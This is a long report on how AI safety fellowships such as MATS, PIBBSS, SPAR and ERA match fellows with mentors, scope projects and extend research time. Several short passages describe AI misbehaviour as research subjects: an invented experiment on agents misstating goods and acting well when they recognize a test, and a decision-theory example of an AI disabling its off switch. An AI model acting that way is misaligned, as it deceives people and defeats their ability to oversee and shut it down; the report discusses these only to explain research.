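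SPAR therefore advises people to apply widely, but doing so helps less than it appears to. If applications succeeded independently of one another, these rates would imply a success rate of roughly 9 percent per application for the first group and 5 percent for the second. People who apply widely probably include projects that suit them less well. An economist who finds only two relevant projects may do better with two careful applications than with eight speculative ones.

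AI Safety Camp, an online program, also posts projects, but outsiders can propose them. It accepts research project leads who are at least a year into a doctorate or have comparable experience. For the 2026 camp, the organizers guaranteed a call to everyone who applied on time, and judged each proposal only after the applicant had a chance to improve it. Successful leads then chose their teams from the people who applied to join.

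An ecologist could create a project that she can't find elsewhere. But she would have to know enough about alignment to defend the idea, and she would be leading a team instead of learning from a mentor. The camp also had no money for stipends when it invited proposals.

All projects in Anthropic's fellowship come from the company's own researchers, who pitch ideas to the fellows. Fellows can ask what a project would involve before they choose one, and they then shape it with the mentor. The work is empirical and has to fit the company's research priorities, so a physicist can join easily, but a political theorist would struggle to find a suitable project. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

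ERA reverses the usual order by admitting fellows before finding them mentors. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program helps admitted fellows work out their goals and initial research directions, and a research manager then looks for an outside expert to fit the project. Fellows may suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final choice. The mentor gives feedback in a weekly one-hour call, a much smaller commitment than designing and directing a project. This arrangement may suit fellows new to alignment best if the research manager can help them find a good question, because the mentor then only has to recognize that the question is good.

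Iliad recruits fellows who already know the kind of mathematics their mentors use, which reduces how much they have to explain to each other. Its fellowships offer mentored research in applied mathematics for alignment, and Iliad's *Announcing* gives "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis of selection for its fall 2026 programs. A physicist and an alignment researcher who both know probability theory can start on the same equations. Iliad added three more cohorts to its 2026 schedule, citing the number and quality of its applicants. However, most ecologists and lawyers would not meet the mathematical standard, and those who did would be chosen for their mathematics rather than their knowledge of ecology or law.

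A program can also offer data in place of a mentor. The Collective Intelligence Project seeks three researchers for its *CIP Research Fellowship*, mainly from political science, sociology, computational social science and computer science. They will work with the organization's surveys of attitudes to AI in more than 70 countries, records of public deliberation, and tests of AI models. Each fellow will take a different theme, such as how trust in institutions affects the kinds of regulation people want.

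Applicants propose their own analysis, and the call for applications does not mention individual mentors, though fellows present early findings to the staff. A political scientist already knows how to use a survey, so the data helps them frame a question. It helps less with questions that surveys can't answer, such as how an AI system comes to have goals.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried a cohort from a single discipline, a seven-month philosophy fellowship for a dozen academic philosophers. CAIS credits them with 21 papers, and it also wanted them to study the current state of AI safety in depth. The fellows could criticize one another's arguments without first explaining their terms, which a lone philosopher among programmers could not do. But a group like this still needs outsiders to point out when a problem interests only philosophers.

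| Program | Where the project comes from | Who decides on the pairing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Usually a stream's agenda | Mentors and applicants, by ranking | 12 weeks |
| PIBBSS | Interviews, or a mentor's list | Organizers and mentors | About 3 months |
| ERA | The fellow, with staff help | A research manager | 10 weeks |
| SPAR | Mentors' posted proposals | Mentors | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week |
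| AI Safety Camp | Project leads' proposals | Project leads | 3 months, at least 10 hours a week for leads |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mentors' pitches | Fellows choose a pitch | 4 months |
| Collective Intelligence Project | The fellow's proposal, using its data | No individual mentor mentioned | 6–9 months, 5–10 hours a week |

### An invented example

Suppose mentors A and B each have an existing project and one funded place. A physicist, an ecologist and an economist apply. Mentor A ranks them in that order. Mentor B ranks the physicist first, the economist second and the ecologist third. The physicist prefers mentor A, and the other two would be happy with either.

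Both mentors want the physicist, who goes to A. B then takes the economist, and the ecologist gets no place, even though A ranked her second. She can't improve her chances by changing her own ranking, because A prefers the physicist to her and B prefers the economist. Economists would call this matching stable, since no mentor and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have now.

Now suppose a donor pays for a second place with A. A takes the ecologist too, and everyone has a place. But she joins a project that A designed before meeting her, so the extra place doesn't produce a research question that needs an ecologist. If A studies the inner workings of language models, she will spend the summer on that and may never use her knowledge of ecosystems.

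Suppose instead that there is no extra money but B interviews the ecologist before ranking anyone. They develop a project on whether scarce computing power would favor general AI agents over specialized ones, drawing on Jan Kulveit's proposal about species in rainforests and deserts. B likes this better than the original project and ranks the ecologist first. The physicist still goes to A, the ecologist goes to B, and this time the economist is not matched.

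The same rule turns rankings into places in all three cases. The ecologist got a project of her own only through the interview, because ranking can only sort people among existing projects. But the interview could not create an extra place. Admitting the economist as well would require money for a third place and time for A or B to supervise a second fellow.

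## How a project is chosen, scoped and supervised

Once a fellow and a mentor are paired, they need a question they can answer in about three months. It may come from the mentor's research, the fellow's discipline, or their conversations. PIBBSS publishes lists of its fellows' projects, which rarely record who had the idea, but readers can usually make a fair guess from the topic.

### Where the question comes from

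In 2023 Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that makes decisions in a "logically updateless" way, a problem alignment researchers had been discussing for years. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, and in the logical version these include mathematical facts it could work out for itself. Soto's mentor was Abram Demski, and PIBBSS later quoted Demski's praise for him to donors. When a project takes on an established problem like this, the mentor knows why it matters and can quickly tell whether a result is new. But the fellow needs the right mathematics, and a background in ecology would help little.

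Matthew Lutz started from his own research on the collective behavior of army ants. According to Nora and Dusan, his 2023 project was about detecting and predicting abilities that emerge in groups of AI systems. He ran experiments to test whether a group of language models could do things that a single, more powerful model could not. A question like this draws on the fellow's expertise, but the mentor has to check that it is relevant to alignment, because studying ants doesn't reliably teach someone which AI failures are likely.

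Another mentor that summer began with only a "general excitement" about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow developed this into several project ideas and carried out one of the most promising. At their meetings he mostly reported the week's findings, while the mentor encouraged him and offered resources and contacts. The mentor's comment is anonymous, but it fits the project of Nischal Mainali, the only fellow on the 2023 list who applied neuroscience to interpretability. He studied language models using methods for describing the activity of whole populations of neurons.

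In Jan Kulveit's proposal about rainforests and deserts, the alignment researcher supplied a finished question. Here the mentor supplied an interest, and the fellow could find the question himself because he knew what neuroscience had to offer. Someone still has to try the methods to see which ones transfer. One fellow in the 2023 survey had learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless in interpretability.

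Fellows can also develop a question together. George Deane and Giles Howdle studied AI systems that represent themselves as having intentions, and whether such systems might learn to plan well and seek power as a result.

At MATS, the mentor usually proposes projects first. According to MATS's *Megan Kinniment*, the page for one stream, fellows receive a list of possible projects, discuss the options, and can suggest their own. MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* describes a stream with a biosecurity component in which the mentors discuss project ideas with the fellow. An outsider can propose an idea under both arrangements, but it has to compete with projects the mentor already wants done. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes research directions as a joint decision, with fellows becoming more independent as the program goes on.

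The origin of a project can also affect whether its results are shared. In 2022, some PIBBSS projects mainly informed the mentor's own research, and PIBBSS noted that such work might never lead to anything public.

### From the reading list to the final talk

Newcomers can't narrow a question sensibly until they know what alignment researchers have already tried. Of the 20 PIBBSS fellows in 2022, six had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, ten had heard of it but did not know the technical discussions, and four knew those discussions. PIBBSS therefore started the fellows on a reading group six weeks before the fellowship.

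The opening retreat near Oxford combined research planning with introductions to AI risk, information theory and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Other sessions covered how to recognize where an analogy fails. During the summer, fellows had weekly check-ins, a visiting speaker about every two weeks, and optional co-working sessions. A few weeks before the end, they met again near Prague to present their work and ask for criticism. They also practiced "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for the underlying claim that would change both their minds.

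The 2023 fellowship had a similar sequence, with written reports added. MATS has fewer fixed points, and most of them come later.

| Stage | PIBBSS, 2023 | MATS, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Reading groups on AI risk | No required course |
| First weeks | Retreat of four or five days, first report | Scoping with the mentor |
| About one month in | Remote work with the mentor | Research plan or project proposal |
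| Middle | Second report, move to a shared office in Prague | Check-ins with the mentor and research manager |
| End | Third report, closing retreat, symposium talk | Poster at a symposium |

In 2023, PIBBSS fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, apart from the retreat, and came together in Prague only after most of them had presumably settled on a question. This was a weakness, because the early weeks are when a newcomer most needs someone nearby to say that an idea is too large or already familiar. In 2024 the fellows spent a full three months in a London office, which removed this problem.

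MATS required fellows in an early cohort to attend seminars and discuss a set curriculum. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (MATS, 2024) reports that these fellows rated both lower than later cohorts did when attendance was optional. MATS concluded that compulsory sessions take time from research and that fellows know best what they need. However, attendance at the optional sessions fell as the program went on.

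That conclusion may not apply to PIBBSS, because a linguist who has just arrived often doesn't know the field well enough to tell which seminars to skip. The ratings also measure how much fellows valued the sessions, not whether the sessions improved their projects.

### Too little on paper in 2022

After the first summer, the organizers believed that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. But outsiders could read little of this work, which the organizers called one of the fellowship's main shortcomings, perhaps the biggest.

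A reader of the organizers' review asked why it named research they were excited about but linked to none of it. The organizers replied that much of the work was still unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, and others wanted to develop their projects further before publishing. There were also worries that some ideas might be dangerous to publish. The organizers had left decisions about publication to fellows and mentors. One of two teams working on a dynamical-systems view of goal-directed behavior had posted updates on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss work in progress.

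Academic incentives explain part of the delay. A postdoc looking for a job needs papers, and a hiring committee in evolutionary biology is unlikely to give much credit for a forum post. A paper takes longer to write and review, so by the time alignment researchers can criticize the idea, the fellow has no time left to change it.

One project from the 2022 fellowship, on motivation and learning across development, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024. Two years is very slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI, so the organizers had reason to worry about speed. But the conference paper probably reached cognitive scientists who would never have seen a forum post. Fellows who expect to return to a university may do best to post an early version and develop the paper afterwards. The organizers moved toward this approach when they decided to encourage fellows to release intermediate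 work.

### The three PIBBSS reports

In 2023 the organizers asked each fellow for a report at the start, middle and end of the summer. Each report covered the research goal, the plan, any progress so far, a theory of change (how the research could eventually reduce the risks from AI) and a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and works out the likely reasons. The reports were meant to help fellows organize their work and keep them accountable for it.

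Suppose a behavioral ecologist arrives with a vague interest in what we can learn about AI deception from animal signals. She knows that animals often signal honestly when dishonesty harms the signaler, for example because others punish cheats. Her first two reports might develop as follows (the project and its results are invented).

| Heading | Start of the summer | Middle of the summer |
|---|---|---|
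| Goal | Find out whether random checks make AI agents more honest when they trade | The same, but only for agents whose instructions reward a high price |
| Plan | Build a game in which one agent sells goods and may misstate their quality; compare no checks, checks on 10 percent of sales and checks on half; repeat with a second language model | Drop the second model; finish the runs in three weeks and then write |
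| Theory of change | Companies will use more agents than they can watch, so they need to know how much checking is enough | The answer would apply mainly to agents that represent competing interests |
| Pre-mortem | The agents never lie, so there is nothing to measure | The agents recognize the game as a test and behave well for that reason |
| Progress | None; a trial of 50 sales comes first | Two false statements in the first trial, 19 in 50 sales after the change of instructions |

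Most of the scoping happens when the fellow turns her original interest into a first goal. "Deception by AI" could occupy a department for years, but she can measure the effect of random checks in one game by September. In the pre-mortem, she imagines the project failing because the agents never lie, so she runs a small trial before building the full experiment. She finds that her first version would have produced almost nothing to measure.

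A good mentor would also question the analogy. A punished animal may lose food or a mate, but an agent in this game loses only points, which may not influence its behavior in the same way. If the checks had no effect, the fellow could not tell whether they were too rare or the penalty had no influence on the agents. She could find out by varying the size of the penalty, but that would take more time, so she might have to drop one of the checking rates.

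By the final report, she can describe what happened with one language model in one game, and which part of the ecological theory she still can't test. The report is also most of a forum post, because it already covers the question, the method, the result and the reasons to doubt it. Fellows used to writing only finished papers may find this the most useful part of the format.

### What improved in 2023

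Nora and Dusan thought the reports were very helpful and increased the amount and quality of fellows' writing. They were considerably more excited about the research than they had been the year before. Their list of 18 fellows marks only one as having submitted no written work. The organizers did not publish a similar list for 2022, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

It is also hard to say what caused the increase in written output. In the same year, PIBBSS added a six-week residency and a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors, and the fellows were more experienced. Any of these changes could have contributed. The date of a public talk serves as a deadline, and one fellow, who had a draft of a paper of more than 70 pages by the end of the summer, credited the Prague office with making it possible to write most of it in about six weeks.

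PIBBSS kept the reports in 2024 and noted more work close to publication that year. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. The feedback also showed a need for more technical support for experiments, which a written report can't provide. A fellow who knows which experiment to run may still spend two weeks getting the code to work.

### The MATS research plan and the research manager

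MATS asks for a similar exercise only once, about a month into the program, and grades it. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) asked that summer's fellows for a document of about two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe the project in no more than 120 characters and add a short abstract. They then set out a threat model (an account of how advanced AI could cause harm), a theory of change with the main ways the project could fail, the work they would do during the program, and what might follow.

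The ecologist could write "Testing whether random checks make AI agents report honestly when they trade with one another", which is under the length limit. Her threat model might be that companies hand decisions to large numbers of agents, which then mislead one another or the people responsible for them. PIBBSS's organizers do not list the threat model as a separate heading, but writing one would force her to explain why dishonest sales agents deserve attention from people worried about much greater dangers.

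Reviewers could give up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work and outputs, so 60 of the 100 points depended on explaining why the project mattered. This could put theoretical work at a disadvantage, since research on what an agent is, for example, may take many steps to affect any real system. But the scoring also rewarded fellows for stating their assumptions and uncertainties, so a proposal that was honest about a long and doubtful route to impact could still score well.

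The plan also gave fellows practice in applying for funding. MATS modeled it on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, where fellows could seek a grant to continue their work. This was useful training for scientists who had only applied to national research councils, but it also encouraged them to choose projects that one group of funders would like.

*D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data, found that fellows' research plan scores were at most weakly correlated with their mentors' later ratings. The correlations for three cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. With 72 to 98 fellows in each cohort, only the largest correlation is arguably distinguishable from chance. Correlations with later publications ranged from −0.04 to 0.08. The analysis recommended keeping the plan because it makes fellows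 think the project through, but not using the score to judge quality. This seems right, because writing a plan can improve a project even if the score doesn't predict how well the project will turn out.

According to MATS, fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported modest average improvements of 1.25 points out of 10 in constructing a theory of change and 1.35 in research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. They reported larger gains in depth of technical skill and breadth of knowledge.

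Mentors spend fairly few hours on supervision. MATS's *Program Overview* for 2024 put a mentor's time at one to two hours a week, plus written messages. Over a ten-week program, that is 10 to 20 hours, and a fellow who arrives without a clear question could spend much of it on scoping.

Research managers also help supervise fellows. According to MATS, they check in regularly, comment on research plans and help when a project stalls. They may also coach fellows on productivity, advise them on careers or help them submit a paper. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, a senior manager leads three or four other research managers. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, gives each fellow separate weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager, and lists scoping among the manager's tasks.

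A research manager can notice that a two-month plan contains four months of work, or that a fellow has avoided the hardest experiment for three weeks. These problems are common in any science, and a fellow from outside the field needs this help as much as a programmer does. Judging whether the research question matters for alignment is harder, and the fellow still depends mainly on the mentor for that.

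PIBBSS had much less staff time. In 2023 two people, together working the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs, organized the whole program for 18 fellows with some outside help. Keeping track of everyone through three short reports per fellow took little time.

### Iterators, Connectors and the time they need

A well-scoped project can still be the wrong training for a particular researcher. When Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024, he argued in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that his own program, MATS, mostly produces "Iterators" and is far from ideal for "Connectors", and that PIBBSS could help fill the gap.

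The terms come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by Kidd and three colleagues, which draws on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and others in the field. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run many experiments, learn quickly from each one and use the results to choose the next. Connectors link theory to experiment. They usually have the technical knowledge to run experiments, but they choose them based on original theoretical ideas, and they sometimes open a new line of research. The paper's examples include Evan Hubinger, who had used human evolution to explain how training can go wrong. Amplifiers, the third type, are best at communicating and managing.

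Iterators can contribute early if they have a problem to work on and people to help. Connectors take much longer because they have to learn several competing theories and test their own ideas by repeatedly arguing with people who know the subject. Kidd thought the ideal program for Connectors would last 12 to 24 months; MATS then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. He also noted that MATS chose fellows to fit mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas, and that it taught scientific and engineering skills more than how to find gaps or carry knowledge between fields.

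The 12 to 24 months is Kidd's estimate, and neither he nor the interview study gives data for it. The categories are also loose, and experienced researchers often don't fit neatly into one, according to the study. But Kidd had little to gain by pointing out the limits of a program he helps to run, and the part about selection matches how MATS describes its admissions.

One argument for training mostly Iterators anyway is that the organizations MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted to hire them, while few wanted more Connectors. Small research groups often existed to pursue one founder's ideas and did not need a second person with a different vision. One interviewee complained that there were many "idea guys" without very good ideas. Academics valued Connectors more than the AI companies and small research groups did, which may reassure fellows who plan to return to a university.

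PIBBSS lasts three months, a quarter of Kidd's minimum. Doctoral or postdoctoral researchers arrive with some of what a Connector needs, since they know a body of theory and have designed research before. But the interview study found that the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it, and experience in another field can't fully replace that. Principles of Intelligence's *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, a listing for the related Iliad fellowship, calls three months "adequate time to generate substantial research outputs". That may well be true, but a person can finish a good project without becoming able to open new lines of research.

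A future Connector may benefit more from the people she meets during the fellowship. One 2023 fellow counted about ten actual or potential collaborators from the program, and about 30 new people they would feel comfortable approaching with research questions. Connectors develop through such conversations, which can continue after the stipend ends.

Of the three researchers Kidd named as highlights of PIBBSS's record, only Adam Shai joined theory to experiment in the way the definition requires. Soto and the law professor Gabriel Weil did original work as three-month fellows, but Soto's was mathematical and Weil's was legal. Shai used computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, to study what happens inside language models, and later founded the research organization Simplex. He did this work as a PIBBSS affiliate, a longer position than the fellowship, after more than a decade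 in neuroscience. Nora Ammann also noted that his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them.

After two years, Ammann was not entirely happy with the fellowship's concrete results, and she had seen attractive theories lead nowhere because they couldn't be tested. She wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious theoretical work that drew on other fields and was also connected to experiments. Her measure of success was an "idea readiness level", adapted from the scale engineers use for new technology. PIBBSS would take ideas at levels 1 to 3 and develop them to levels 5 to 7, when they would have enough evidence to attract other support.

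Kidd worried that PIBBSS might give up unusual ideas in the process. Adam Scholl doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied much on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Lucas Teixeira, who directed research at PIBBSS, thought it would have, and expected that Carnot and Shannon had learned a lot from the industrial technology around them. Teixeira added that the fellowship should not be limited to one director's taste.

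Ammann's rule seems sensible for a three-month project, because an early experiment is one of the few ways a newcomer can discover a mistake before the summer is over. But the rule favors theories that can be tested easily now, and some good theories won't be easy to test for years. Those need a longer position or a mentor who is willing to wait.

### What can follow the first three months

MATS has changed more than PIBBSS in this respect since Kidd wrote. MATS reported in early 2026 that fellows could apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months and that about 75 percent of fellows continued. Decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. According to a MATS job-board notice (2026), over 80 percent of those who apply are successful.

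Plan scores are only weakly related to mentors' ratings. If the reviewers judge milestones much as earlier graders did, they are either assessing something mentors overlook or adding a lot of noise. The published correlations aren't enough to tell which. Because most applicants are successful, the review probably decides only a few cases.

The extension now accounts for about 60 percent of the months of research in MATS. Research managers stay involved during it, and one writes in *About my Job* that most of the experience described there comes from the extension in London.

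| Route | Approximate total time |
|---|---|
| PIBBSS Fellowship alone | 3 months |
| Pivotal with its longest extension | 8 months |
| MATS in 2024 with extension | 6 months |
| MATS in 2026 with extension | 9 to 15 months |
| PIBBSS Fellowship, then affiliateship | 9 to 15 months |
| Fields Institute postdoctoral post | 24 months |

By 2026, most MATS fellows were staying for roughly nine months or more, and those with the longest extensions were within Kidd's range. He considered MATS unsuitable for Connectors, but it now gives most of its fellows more time than the program he recommended to Connectors instead. His argument about selection still holds, because a fellow whom a mentor chose for an existing agenda may spend the extra months on that agenda. But an outsider with her own idea might reasonably join a MATS stream, spend three months learning the field and, if her mentor agrees,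 develop the idea during the extension.

PIBBSS offers far fewer longer-term places. When it launched its affiliateship in late 2023, it expected to hire two to six people over six months. Affiliates receive a full-time salary and pursue their own agendas, with help adapted to each person. The first term is six months and, according to PIBBSS, can be extended to 12 after a review. The position is for people who can already direct their own research, so it suits a fellow who finishes the summer with a developed agenda better than one who has only just found a question.

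Guillaume Corlouer was a fellow in 2023, when he studied how a standard training method behaves in simple statistical models. The following year, as an affiliate, he co-wrote a study of lying in language models. Others have become affiliates without first being fellows. PIBBSS pairs affiliates from theoretical fields with experienced machine-learning engineers, who provide the kind of technical support the 2024 fellows lacked.

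Money limits how many fellows can continue. PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow would cost $30,000 for three months and an affiliate $50,000 for six. An affiliate is slightly cheaper per month, but a full year would cost as much as three additional fellows. In January 2025, PIBBSS planned to spend any extra general donations on fellows before affiliates. Around the same time, *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* mentioned three researchers in six-month positions and a search for funds to support longer ones. The 2024 feedback had included requests for more structured support after the fellowship, but the call for the PIBBSS cohort in Cape Town offers a closing retreat and a symposium, with no funded extension.

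The two-year postdoctoral posts that PrincInt advertised with the Fields Institute for 2026 come closest to what Kidd had in mind. They pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year and provide mentors from both mathematics and AI safety. A university department would also recognize a postdoc at a mathematics institute, which should reduce the conflict between alignment work and an academic career. But the topics are all mathematical, such as the geometry of how networks learn and methods from statistical physics for describing very large networks. A physicist could apply, but an ecologist or a lawyer who needs a two-year post would have to look elsewhere.

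## Which research areas outside knowledge reached

PIBBSS's organizers judged that their 2022 fellows made steadier progress on the theory of agents and complex systems than on alignment research with current machine-learning methods. In their review of that summer, they sorted the 18 projects into six areas and compared how well knowledge from other fields had carried over into each.

| Area | Typical subjects | Projects | Fellows (approximate) |
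|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What agency, optimization and cognition are | 4 | 5 |
| Alignment of complex systems | How adaptive behavior arises in systems with many parts | 3 | 4 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | How minds work; whether a digital mind could have moral status | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | Learning human values, interpretability, training, deception by models | 5 | 5 |
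| Machine-learning ethics | How AI affects what people know and believe | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | Experiments and engineering with existing models | 2 | 2 |

The organizers grouped nine projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds as theory. Roughly half gained "research momentum", a term the review does not define. The five projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment varied more. Some went well, but mentors were less excited about this group afterwards than about the rest, and success was strongly correlated with whether the fellow already knew machine learning.

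The review gives no success rate for ethics or applied work, the two smallest practical areas. The organizers thought that ethics was already a busy field, but that careful philosophical work could draw attention to questions it had missed. They were warier of applied work, because people can call research "safety" when it mainly makes AI more capable. They thought the two applied fellows understood that risk.

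Outside knowledge seemed to reach theoretical research most easily, where it would take longest to be useful. This is awkward for PIBBSS, which considered prosaic alignment very likely to be critically important, since it is closest to the methods companies might use. Theory mostly helps indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI will behave or by informing later work on interpretability and on specifying goals.

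### Why theory was easier to enter

The organizers attributed this to shared vocabulary. Researchers in decision theory, information theory, complex systems and cognitive science already work on questions like those in agent foundations and describe them in much the same terms, so PIBBSS only had to nudge them toward the versions that matter for alignment.

Decision theory shows why an AI system might disable its off switch. To find an action's expected utility, a decision theorist multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose an AI system assigns 10 points to finishing its task and none to being off, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it disables the switch, its expected utility is 10. A system that maximizes expected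 utility will therefore disable the switch.

An economist can follow this argument, question its assumptions and propose a different agent without knowing how a neural network works. Cecilia Wood's 2023 project started from similar concepts. According to PIBBSS, she studied agents that can change their own utility functions, and whether less aggressive kinds of optimization would persist after such changes.

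Shared words can also mislead. Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, while alignment researchers often want to know where the preferences come from and whether the system has stable ones. An economist and an alignment researcher could discuss "agents" for weeks, and think the project was going well, before noticing that they mean different things. By contrast, a biologist will quickly notice if nothing in a neural network corresponds to a species.

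### Evolution and training compared

The organizers gave applying evolutionary theory to deep learning as their example of a difficult transfer. They thought researchers would first need a much better account of how the two correspond, which the review doesn't include.

Natural selection requires variation between individuals, inheritance of some of the differences, and selection, meaning that some variants leave more offspring than others. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step follows this rule:

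change in weights = −(learning rate) × (slope of the loss)

Quantitative geneticists use an equation that looks very similar:

change in average traits = (heritable variation) × (slope of the logarithm of average fitness)

Natural selection and gradient descent are different processes, even if fitness is treated as the opposite of loss. Selection can only use differences that already exist in a population, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction for a single network. For example, two independent traits might both increase fitness, each with a slope of 1. If the heritable variation is 0.5 for one trait and zero for the other, the average of the first rises by 0.5 in a generation and the average of the second stays the same, however useful a change would be. In gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, two weights that would both reduce the loss, again with slopes of size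 1, both move by 0.1.

| In evolution | Closest match in training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between individuals | Random differences between batches of training examples | The examples vary, but there is only one network |
| Inheritance | Each step starts from the weights the last step produced | The network keeps every adjustment; animals do not pass on most of what they learn through their genes |
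| Selection | The loss | Reproduction tests the whole organism; gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight |
| Genetic drift | Noise from using small batches | Drift affects traits that make no difference to fitness; the noise does not affect weights that make no difference to the loss |

The analogy to genetic drift is probably the most instructive failure. Drift is random change in a population, and it is strongest when the population is small. Small batches also make training noisier, so a biologist might treat batch size as population size and apply the theory of neutral evolution, which deals with changes that neither help nor harm.

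The theory would then give wrong predictions. If a weight has no effect on the loss for any example, its slope is zero in every batch and plain gradient descent never moves it, whereas a neutral trait in a population keeps drifting. A biologist who knows how gradient descent works could notice this difference in an afternoon, but one who doesn't might spend a summer on a project that overlooks it. This is a good reason to believe the organizers' explanation, and suggests why prior knowledge of machine learning helped.

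Some comparisons between AI training and evolution hold up because they don't require a population. One is Evan Hubinger's argument that training, like evolution, can produce goals it did not select for, although the comparison alone can't show how likely that outcome is. Arguments about group selection or competition between species do require a population, so they fit the development of successive versions of a model better than the training of a single one. A company may train several versions, keep the best and develop the next versions from it. This process has variation, inheritance and selection, but it resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild.

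Outside knowledge also reached research on groups of AI agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes how Aron Vallinder and his mentor, Edward Hughes, studied cultural evolution, the change in behaviors that individuals learn from one another. They asked when stable norms of cooperation would emerge among language-model agents playing economic games. The agents formed a real population, so Vallinder did not have to find one inside the training process.

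Neuroscience is easier to apply to prosaic alignment than evolutionary biology is. Neuroscientists record how many cells respond to a stimulus, much as interpretability researchers record how many artificial units respond to an input. A neuroscientist therefore knows what to measure, although the methods may still fail, as one 2023 fellow found. The same fellow came away thinking that some regularities might occur in both biological and artificial networks and that a general theory could connect them. The vocabulary problem therefore depends on which two fields are paired, and the category "prosaic alignment" is too broad to show this.

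### How far to trust the 2022 comparison

The numbers are much less convincing than the explanation. Half of the nine theoretical projects would be four or five successes. PIBBSS wrote that "some" of the five projects on prosaic foundations succeeded, so presumably at least two did. Suppose the true figures were five of nine and two of five. If the seven successes had been spread at random among the 14 projects, the theoretical group would have had five or more of them half the time.

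The evidence for a link with machine-learning experience is only slightly stronger. Even if two of the five prosaic projects succeeded, and the fellows behind them were the only ones who already knew machine learning, chance alone would produce that match one time in ten. The real correlation may have been weaker, and fellows who knew machine learning may also have been better prepared in other ways.

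The organizers were judging a program they had designed, and the vocabulary explanation also came from them. Mentors' views provided a partial check, but only ten of the 14 mentors answered the survey, an average of fewer than two for each of the six areas.

Judging projects by "momentum" may also favor theory, because a conceptual project can gain momentum when a few people find it promising, while an experiment can show that a project on current models doesn't work. The prosaic projects may have disappointed mentors partly because their failures were easier to see. Nora Ammann was later disappointed by theories that nobody could test, so momentum was not a reliable sign that a theoretical project would produce a result.

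PIBBSS planned three remedies. It would teach fellows about machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, and improve its teaching on information theory and reinforcement learning. It would give fellows more research help, especially on prosaic projects. It would also give more weight to some prior experience of machine learning when selecting applicants for those projects. The first two remedies would let outsiders do this work, but the third would exclude more of them. If later prosaic projects went better, it would be hard to tell which remedy was responsible.

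### The dispute over mainstream research

By 2024 a larger share of projects was on prosaic alignment. In 2022 it was seven of 18, including the two applied ones. In 2024 it was seven of twelve, by a rough count from PIBBSS's published project descriptions, including Vallinder's study of language-model agents and Yevgeny Liokumovich's work on the mathematics of statistical learning. Only about three of the 2024 projects were on the general theory of agents or complex systems. Someone else could reasonably classify two or three of the projects differently.

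Ryan Kidd feared that PIBBSS was moving away from unusual basic research toward mainstream interpretability. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he accepted that this might make fundraising easier but thought it would be a mistake. He believed the field needed a home for "weird ideas", and PIBBSS seemed to him the most reputable and competent candidate.

Kidd thought some of this research was unlikely to prove useful but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. For example, early AI systems might fail to help solve the problem, or a system's abilities might suddenly grow beyond what its safety methods could handle. He also thought basic research would be more valuable if very capable AI took longer to arrive. He still preferred the mix at MATS, where about half the technical research was basic and half applied. He counted interpretability as basic research, so his objection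 was to PIBBSS doing what others already did.

A commenter called James doubted that research on agent foundations would work as insurance. Even if the research was good, he expected AI developers to use much easier methods, which would probably be enough if progress was gradual but would fail if it was sudden. Kidd replied that his view depended less on the speed of progress than on how long it would take to reach very capable AI and whether abilities would suddenly outrun safety methods. James later said the best argument he knew for agent foundations was that people might need it to oversee alignment research done by AI.

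Clem von Stengel, who had led the 2024 fellowship, thought Kidd's case was too narrow because a better understanding of agency, minds and learning would be valuable in many possible futures, including ones without an explosion in AI capabilities. Von Stengel also expected basic research to benefit greatly from close contact with experiments and to inform prosaic work fairly soon. If so, PIBBSS does not have to choose between basic research and prosaic work as sharply as Kidd feared.

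Ammann similarly wanted theory connected to experiments. She thought a good theory should let people build something that reliably does what they intended. She would not reject a project because it had no test yet, but she thought finding a test would be a major source of progress. This was one reason she favored a cohort with 10 to 15 percent empirical machine learning, though she worried about going above 20 percent.

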